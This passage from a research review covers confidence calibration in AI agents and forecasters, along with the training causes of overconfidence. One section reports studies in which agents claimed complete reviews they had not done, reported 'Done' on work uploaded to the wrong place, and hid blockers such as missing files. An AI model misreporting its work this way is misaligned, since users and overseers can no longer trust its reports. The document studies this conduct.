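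Part of that error may arise because the agents rated one thing and were scored on another. They were prompted to state their confidence after each action, which Matsnev defines as confidence that the action makes progress towards completing the task. But the ECE compares the confidence at the last step with the success of the whole task. An agent could reasonably be 90% sure that clicking on a product is a sensible move even if the purchase as a whole is likely to fail.

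Discrimination was much better on some tasks than on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 on the ordinary shopping and household benchmarks, but only 0.42 to 0.73 on the copied websites. Failure is probably easier to recognise in a household simulation, where an agent may still be looking for a mug when its run ends, than in a coding task, where a faulty patch can look just like a good one.

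High discrimination can also come from the length of a run. When Matsnev multiplied the confidences from all steps, AUROC on the household tasks was 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, so their products contained more numbers below 1 and came out smaller. The formula in the paper takes a root that would remove most of this effect, but the Brier scores for the random numbers fit only the plain product. Ranking runs by their number of steps, with shorter ones first, gave the highest AUROC, 0.96 to 0.99.

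### Repeating a data analysis

Many tasks, including most data analysis, have no test that settles whether the result is right. But a data analyst can check whether another reasonable analysis would reach the same conclusion. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether footballers with darker skin receive more red cards. The model answered each question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

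The researchers ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that should not affect the conclusion, such as extra columns of irrelevant data. They ran another 100 after shuffling the data to destroy any real relationship. A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer.

These estimates had a rank correlation with the actual share of more positive answers of 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. Most of the estimates were between 30 and 70. The actual shares should vary far more, from 0 for the most positive run in a set to nearly 100 for the most negative.

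The supervising agent was therefore poor at recognising an unusual result, which is different from being overconfident about success. The outcome measured here is also whether a conclusion is stable, and a hundred runs can agree on a wrong one. Still, a user who runs the analysis only once needs some warning when the result is a fluke. A single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets, although six of the datasets failed at least one of the researchers' two checks for a stable, data-based "yes".

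### Obstacles and gaps that agents leave out of their reports

People who use agents often see only a final message, with no percentage for the agent's confidence, and a plain "done" implies near-certainty. Studies of more recent models have compared such messages with the work the agents did.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, five jobs that required reviewing a set of files. Each set was short enough for every model to process at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent read one distinctive line. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Together, these two outcomes made up from 59% of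 incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. These false claims differ from miscalibration in the usual sense because they concern past actions and the agent's own record contradicts them, so better forecasting would not fix the problem. Logs show which files an agent opened, but another language model judged what its report claimed.

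An agent can also complete every step it reports and still not finish the job. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change request the user wanted updated was not updated. Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 69.3% overstated success. This figure doesn't measure how common such claims are across all reports.

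Newer models can be less likely than older ones to report problems with their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

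Leaving out an obstacle makes success look more likely than it is, although the models might have given a low probability if asked. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so in those cases the models probably had the information and left it out.

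## How well do AI forecasts match real events?

A model may have seen the answers to benchmark questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says tests on future events carry no such risk because the answers, such as next month's inflation rate, do not exist yet. The drawback is that the outcomes can take years to arrive.

In forecasts of events, overconfident probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and underconfident ones are too close to 50%, because a forecast of 10% expresses 90% confidence that the event won't happen. A researcher who computes the signed gap directly from these probabilities can miss overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to half the events and 5% to the rest, and 75% of the first group and 25% of the second happen. The mean probability and the share of events that happen are both 50%, so the gap is zero. The researcher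 should first convert each forecast into confidence in the more likely outcome. That confidence is always 95%, but the forecaster is right only 75% of the time, so the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

ForecastBench gives AI systems rounds of 500 questions whose answers are not yet known and scores the forecasts as the answers arrive. Half of the questions are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Manifold, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The other half are dataset questions, made by filling templates with figures from sources such as Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. They ask, for example, whether a share price will be higher on a later date.

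On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents implies roughly a 62% chance. The prompt for a market question includes the price from ten days before the forecast is due.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Because forecasters answer different questions, the benchmark also adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the public code and found that the market index amounts to

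adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where *C* is the market's mean Brier score over the whole pool of settled market questions. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is −0.0173, and with *C* at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 75.6.

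The index for the same forecasts can therefore change over time. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts. The growing pool of questions had become harder, which raised *C* by 37%.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

About forty superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, and the benchmark still uses their median forecast as its expert standard. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

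On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they do not show it either. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI system to do so.

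Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company had raised another problem in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. ForecastBench asks about events from a week to ten years ahead, but the questions settled so far are mostly short-term and mostly dataset questions, where AI systems benefit from plentiful historical data.

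The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded part of this in its July post, where it warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Because the forecasts are old, the superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. This does not show that superforecasters are still ahead. The bias towards short-term questions will be a longer-lasting problem, because the long-term questions in a new round will also take years to settle.

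Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of separate question sets. In early 2026, it gave ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots the same 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots, which it had chosen by their results on other questions. For each question, the score was

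100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

The bots averaged −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03, or about 18% less probability. The −1.25 average supports near-parity between the two teams on questions that settle within a few months, and it doesn't rely on old human forecasts. However, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

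### How copying a price earns a good score

An AI system can do well on market questions by copying the market price, without knowing anything about the events. If an event has probability *q*, the expected Brier penalty for a forecast *c* is (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is almost zero when the copied price is close to *q*. The second term is small when *q* is near 0 or 1, as it is for many ForecastBench questions, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

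Dominus calculated that a model would earn an index of 70.9 by submitting the price in its prompt unchanged. ForecastBench's own test models averaged about 51.5 without the price, close to the score for always saying 50%. With the price they reached 68.1, so they would have done better by copying it. Some models came close to copying it. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched exactly.

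A high index on market questions therefore needs to be compared with the market's. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market in August 2026. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better, but chance would produce about two such results among so many forecasters.

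Dominus still takes those two results seriously because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is a good reason for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system for scoring well on much the same questions.

The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus concludes that no forecaster demonstrably beat the price in its prompt, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so a system that copied the price in its prompt would count as slightly worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above 70.9, the score for copying that price, although chance may explain some of them.

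Small advantages over a market take many questions to detect. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) measure a forecaster's edge as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. If the price is 60%, the forecast is 80% and the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the edge is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. They calculate that a study needs about 350 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02, and about four times as many for 0.01. The superforecasters' estimated edge of 0.017 comes from 57 questions.

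A forecast can also be less accurate than the market price but contain information that the price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that develops forecasting systems, tests whether forecasts add such information by comparing predictions based on the price alone with predictions based on both the price and the forecast. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds, adding an AI model's forecast improved the log score by about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding a superforecaster's forecast improved it by about 0.09, but human forecasts were available for only one round.

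AI systems that do their own research may add more to existing forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested one on 1,610 questions. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) compared a search agent with a baseline that used no AI. On market questions, the baseline copied the market price, and the agent scored 2.3 index points higher, which was not statistically significant. Dataset questions had no price to copy, so the baseline used historical frequencies, and the agent's lead of 4.5 points was significant.

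### 3,000 Polymarket questions without prices or search

In their Polymarket study, Li and colleagues removed both sources of help by giving six models only the text of each question and asking for a probability. They compared these forecasts with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions whose answer was yes. On events from mid-2025 onwards, the constant had a Brier score of 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a modest but statistically significant improvement. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.210, too close to the constant to distinguish, and the smaller scored 0.234, which is worse.

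The comparison with the constant forecast is slightly unfair to the models because the constant uses the true share of yes answers, which no forecaster would know in advance. The study does not compare the models with market prices, so it cannot show how much better a forecaster could have done.

Newer Claude models were no better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, by 0.009. Topic made a larger difference, with Opus 4.1 scoring 0.102 on geopolitics, although from only 34 questions, and 0.205 on sport. The Claude models also tended to miss the same events (their squared errors on later events had an average correlation of 0.75), so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

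Poor discrimination hurt Claude Opus's forecasts of later events more than poor calibration did. The model's probabilities were fairly close to the observed frequencies, and perfect calibration would have improved its Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. But the probabilities did little to separate events that happened from those that didn't, and the model's resolution was less than a sixth that of a forecaster that always knew the outcome.

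### Too extreme or too close to 50%?

Neither the reliability term nor a ranking by Brier Index shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and direct evidence on this is mixed. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to forecast, that names an answer and states its confidence. In 29,600 forecasts on 296 questions, they found it overconfident across ten levels of randomness in its choice of tokens. An earlier study by Lukas Nel, which Li and colleagues cite, also found leading models of 2025 systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market.

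*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compares football results with the probabilities that seven models gave to a home win, a draw and an away win. The models' average probabilities broadly match how often each result occurred, with no consistent error in either direction. But averaging pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, so individual models could still be overconfident.

In Murphy, recalibration did not clearly improve the forecasts of a stronger system, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalibration corrects forecasts that are consistently too extreme or too close to 50%, so this suggests that the agent's systematic error was small. However, the agent also saw market prices, which may have steadied its forecasts.

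FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* reports underconfidence in Claude Opus 4.6. When asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, the model multiplied the primary turnout by the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout and got 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, the UN Security Council adopted a ceasefire resolution after the model had given this an 8% chance, even though the model had correctly described how it might happen.

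In these examples, the model gave too little weight to its own analysis, which is different from giving forecasts too close to 50%. The 8% forecast implied 92% confidence that the event wouldn't happen, so by the usual measure it was a very confident error. The examples also come from a review of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they cannot show how often the model is too cautious.

Small models and models from 2025 tended to be overconfident. The few results for stronger systems show no large bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence, but this evidence is too limited to establish that the best current forecasters are well calibrated.

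### Answers that leak into tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often ask models about events that have already happened and treat the answers as forecasts. The outcome can leak into such a test through the model's training data or through a search that returns an article written after the event. High confidence then reflects knowledge of the result, and the model looks better calibrated than it would be in real use.

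Li and colleagues treated events from 30 June 2025 onwards as unknown to all their models, but they list January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data. About 480 of the 1,152 events they treated as unknown to Sonnet 4.6 happened before then, so its training data may have included the outcomes. Sonnet 4.6 still scored no better than Sonnet 4.5, so any leak had little visible effect in that study.

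Murphy used four safeguards to keep information from after the forecast date out of searches. The search engine filtered pages by date, a language model removed results that revealed later information, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the system blocked websites that publish the outcomes. A second model checked the remaining results and still found later information in 1.5% of them. If an agent kept 20 results per question and leaks were independent, about a quarter of questions would have at least one leak, although not every leak reveals the answer.

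Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, replaced live search with a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each Polymarket question, they chose a past date and let the model read only what people had posted before it. The database enforces the date limit on every request, so the model cannot get around it. All nine models tested were released before the events, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training.

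Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped most on topics such as sport and awards, where Reddit users discussed relevant facts beforehand. It made forecasts worse on questions about whether a song would top the American charts. Most songs don't, and the models without search usually predicted that, but the search agent treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would.

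The scores also show overconfidence. Without the archive, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was right on 56% of questions but had a Brier score of 0.375, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. A forecaster with that accuracy would get that score by stating about 92% confidence every time. Reading the archive made the model less overconfident but hardly changed its accuracy. Its score improved to 0.292, which corresponds to a constant confidence of about 78%.

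However, the choice of questions favours search, because Ye and colleagues kept only those for which the archive contained strong evidence for the actual outcome. This selection leaves out questions on which the discussion was misleading, and a real forecaster could not make it without knowing the outcomes. The researchers also balanced yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the original markets ended in no. A model that rightly expected most events not to happen would look badly calibrated on the balanced set. Hindcast is therefore better suited to comparing models, or the same model with and without evidence, than to estimating how well calibrated a system would be in use.

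### Are market prices calibrated?

Markets are a useful standard only if their prices match how often events happen. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each field and time before settlement, Le fitted the equation

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here *p* is the price and *P* the actual frequency of the event. If *a* is close to zero, a slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are the results for three fields on Kalshi:

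| Field | Slope, last hour | Slope, 12–24 hours before | Slope, 1 week to 1 month before | ECE, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 0.117 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 0.008 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 0.016 |

Political prices were underconfident at almost every stage. With a slope of 1.83 and *a* at zero, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45, so the pattern is not limited to one exchange. Weather prices in the last hours were overconfident.

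The millions of trades are not all independent evidence, because many concern the same event. Le's political data from Kalshi cover only about 850 separate events, and one surprising election can affect many contracts at once. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes between fields, periods and trade sizes is noise, but politics still differs from the other fields after allowing for that noise.

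An AI system that copies political prices will copy their underconfidence. A system can also beat such prices without knowing more about politics. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that a forecaster's edge has two parts:

edge = (forecaster's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability term − forecaster's reliability term)

The second part depends only on calibration. In Le's data, the reliability term for political prices on Kalshi was 0.024. A forecaster that moved each price away from 50% by the right amount could gain nearly 0.024, more than the estimated edge of Cassi's system (0.022) or the superforecasters (0.017) on ForecastBench. ForecastBench does not use Kalshi prices and covers many other topics, so this potential gain does not explain their results. But an edge over a market is evidence of better knowledge only if it remains after the market's prices are recalibrated.

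## How does overconfidence arise in training?

Pretraining encourages calibration because it penalises a model by the log score of its next-token predictions. Correcting any consistent overconfidence or underconfidence lowers this penalty, called the loss. Pretrained models still generate false statements, and post-training often makes them overconfident.

### Calibration after pretraining

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how training a model to predict tokens can produce calibrated answers. If, on some questions, a model gives its most common answer in 70% of runs but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of that answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the meanings of its answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would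 lower its loss.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing a word, how often it will give each answer.

Their experiments support the explanation. In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they sampled 50 answers per question and measured confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. When pretrained models reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation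 before doing it.

### The theorem on generated errors

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang proved that calibrated pretraining leads to errors even if the training data contain none. They start with a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random, with every error equally likely. A language model can take this test if it accepts each text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

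error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of texts the model generates that are errors, and the misjudgment rate is the share of test items it classifies wrongly. |V| is the number of valid texts, so the first correction is small when possible errors far outnumber valid texts. The second correction, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

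The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each error is 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test. The model can also misjudge valid texts by rejecting them because their probability is too low. If δ is small, the model must still generate low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for only a small amount of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

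Pretraining should make δ small for the reason Nakkiran and colleagues give. If the model generated texts above the threshold too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would lower its loss.

A second version of the theorem covers answers to prompts. It assumes that the training data are ideal dialogues whose prompts have the same distribution as those the model will receive. Kalai and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic and expect even more errors when it does not hold.

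### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays illustrate the theorem for facts that follow no pattern. A model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so on average it misjudges half of the test items about that person. If unseen facts make up a fifth of what the model must produce, its misjudgment rate is at least about 10%, and its error rate is at least about 20%.

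Nobody can count the unseen facts directly, but facts that appear only once provide an estimate. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples so far were one-offs, about 20% of further examples should be new. Kalai and colleagues' bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. The share is of examples, not of distinct facts. If 100 statements of birthdays include 20 one-offs and 80 about ten celebrities, *s* is 20%, although two thirds of the people appear only once.

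For birthdays, 2/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If *s* = 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 19% with a billion examples, because the sampling term is also about half a point. With a million, the sampling term is 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%. With ten thousand, the formula gives no minimum above zero.

The bound is nearly as high as it could be. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training data, guesses at random on the others, and answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the data. With enough examples, its error rate is almost exactly *s*.

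Not all errors involve rare facts. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store references less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount letters because they process tokens, which often contain several letters.

### How a calibrated model can be wrong so often

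Suppose a pretrained model completes "She was born on" for a person whose birthday it has never seen. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, it is perfectly calibrated, because each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But whichever date it generates will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The sentence will probably contain no hedge, because most sentences about birthdays don't, so a reader who sees only the date can't tell how uncertain the model was.

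A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. But abstentions would be far more common in its output than in the training data, so its miscalibration, δ, would be large and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

Their δ is therefore very different from the calibration of a model's confidence in its own answers. It compares two totals at a single threshold, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Nakkiran and colleagues' measure is closer to confidence in an answer. By that measure, a pretrained model that gives a different date almost every time rightly has a confidence of a few per cent. The theorem explains why pretrained models generate falsehoods, but not why a model would state 95% confidence in one.

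Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem's predictions by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

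Researchers deliberately miscalibrated a small language model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training. Its rate of false statements fell by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. A proof and an experiment therefore support the link between one-off facts and errors, at least in small models. The benefit of deliberate miscalibration is less certain. Two of the theorem's authors reviewed the paper.

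### What post-training changes

A study by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in 2023 found that pretrained models were fairly well calibrated and that post-training, including training on human ratings, made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, checked whether this still holds. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, using token probabilities. They also tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. The averages over the six models are:

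| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, same prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all six models after post-training. Both models in each pair start from the same pretrained model and receive the same prompt, so the comparison is good evidence that post-training causes the increase. The smaller effect of the chat format is less certain. Most of the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the researchers used only 285 questions.

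The comparison does not show which part of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues looked at Mistral-7B after three successive training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model was better calibrated after each of the first two stages than after DPO. This fits their theory, because the first two stages use the log score and DPO does not.

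Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed another model, Tülu 3, through four stages on 22,267 factual questions. They counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%:

| Stage | Right, at 95% or more | Wrong, at 95% or more | Share of these answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
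| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

At most 5% of such answers should be wrong, so only the pretrained model met the standard. In this case, supervised fine-tuning already caused some of the overconfidence. These figures need confirmation, because two other tables in the paper contradict each other on whether post-training raised or lowered the same models' accuracy.

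Supervised fine-tuning can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while further reinforcement learning and DPO did not fix the calibration. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included self-evaluation examples, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. It does show that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the examples.

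### Reward models that prefer confident wording

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident wording higher scores whether or not the answer is right, the language model can raise its score by sounding sure.

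In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of a response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the response was one people had rejected. Language models trained on human preferences also rated their confidence mostly near the top of the scale, while their earlier versions used a wider range.

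These two findings alone would not show that the reward model causes the overconfidence, so Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one, then used it in reinforcement learning. The resulting language models had a lower ECE than those trained with the ordinary reward model, and their accuracy was similar or better. On school mathematics, the ECE of a Llama model fell by 6.4 percentage points. Asking for confidence during training while keeping the ordinary reward model did not work as well.

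Changing the reward model changes a language model's stated confidence. It is less clear how much of the original overconfidence comes from the reward model's bias toward high confidence ratings, because the new reward model both removed that bias and taught calibration, which could offset overconfidence from any source. The ordinary training run also didn't include requests for confidence ratings, so the bias had little opportunity to affect the language model directly. A broader preference for confident wording could still have had an effect.

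Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a widely used ranking. It compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

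Fein and colleagues also identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones. Removing it reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models without noticeably harming their other judgments. They did not train language models with these reward models, so their study shows that the bias persists in reward models but not that current chatbots have learned it.

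*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which reward models gave plain statements higher scores than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. This suggests that the bias comes from the people who rated the responses, who disliked hedging more than they liked emphasis, but the hedged responses in the data could also have been worse in other ways.

### Rewards for correct answers

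Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can cause overconfidence even though it doesn't rely on human preferences. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model answers A in 60% of runs and B in the rest, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but if it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones therefore favours always answering A. As the model learns to do so, its token probability for A and the agreement among its repeated answers approach 100%, while its accuracy reaches only 60%. The log score used in pretraining would penalise this change heavily.

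In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on such rewards raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 and its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362, although accuracy improved. These figures come from a single year's problems in a mathematics competition. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, and attributes this to rewards that do not penalise guessing.

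In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced overconfidence to one step of a training algorithm called GRPO. They trained models to predict outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Models trained this way gave overconfident probabilities, but models trained with two other algorithms, or with GRPO without the division, were well calibrated. This isolates a cause more cleanly than any comparison of finished models, but the experiment covered only predictions of chance outcomes, so it doesn't show how much the division contributes to overconfidence on factual questions.

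One of the two well-calibrated algorithms was PPO. Leng and colleagues had found that PPO worsened calibration when they used it with a biased reward model, so the choice of reward can evidently matter as much as the algorithm.

Reinforcement learning doesn't damage every form of confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained this way had poorly calibrated confidence before it began to reason, but its confidence after reasoning was a better guide to which answers were reliable than that of models trained by two other methods. Reasoning models were also much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, where researchers measured stated confidence. The argument about answers A and B applies to token probabilities and repeated answers, but not necessarily to stated confidence, because a model could give the same answer every time and still state 60% confidence in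 it.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. In one version the answer was in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and in the other it was in the user's message.

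The headline result is that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers. This is a difference in percentage points, averaged over the six models, for the form of confidence with the largest gap. The table gives the results on MMLU, including a separate test of GPT-5.2:

| Form of confidence | Extra confidence in own answer, six models | Extra ECE, six models | Extra confidence in own answer, GPT-5.2 |
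|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
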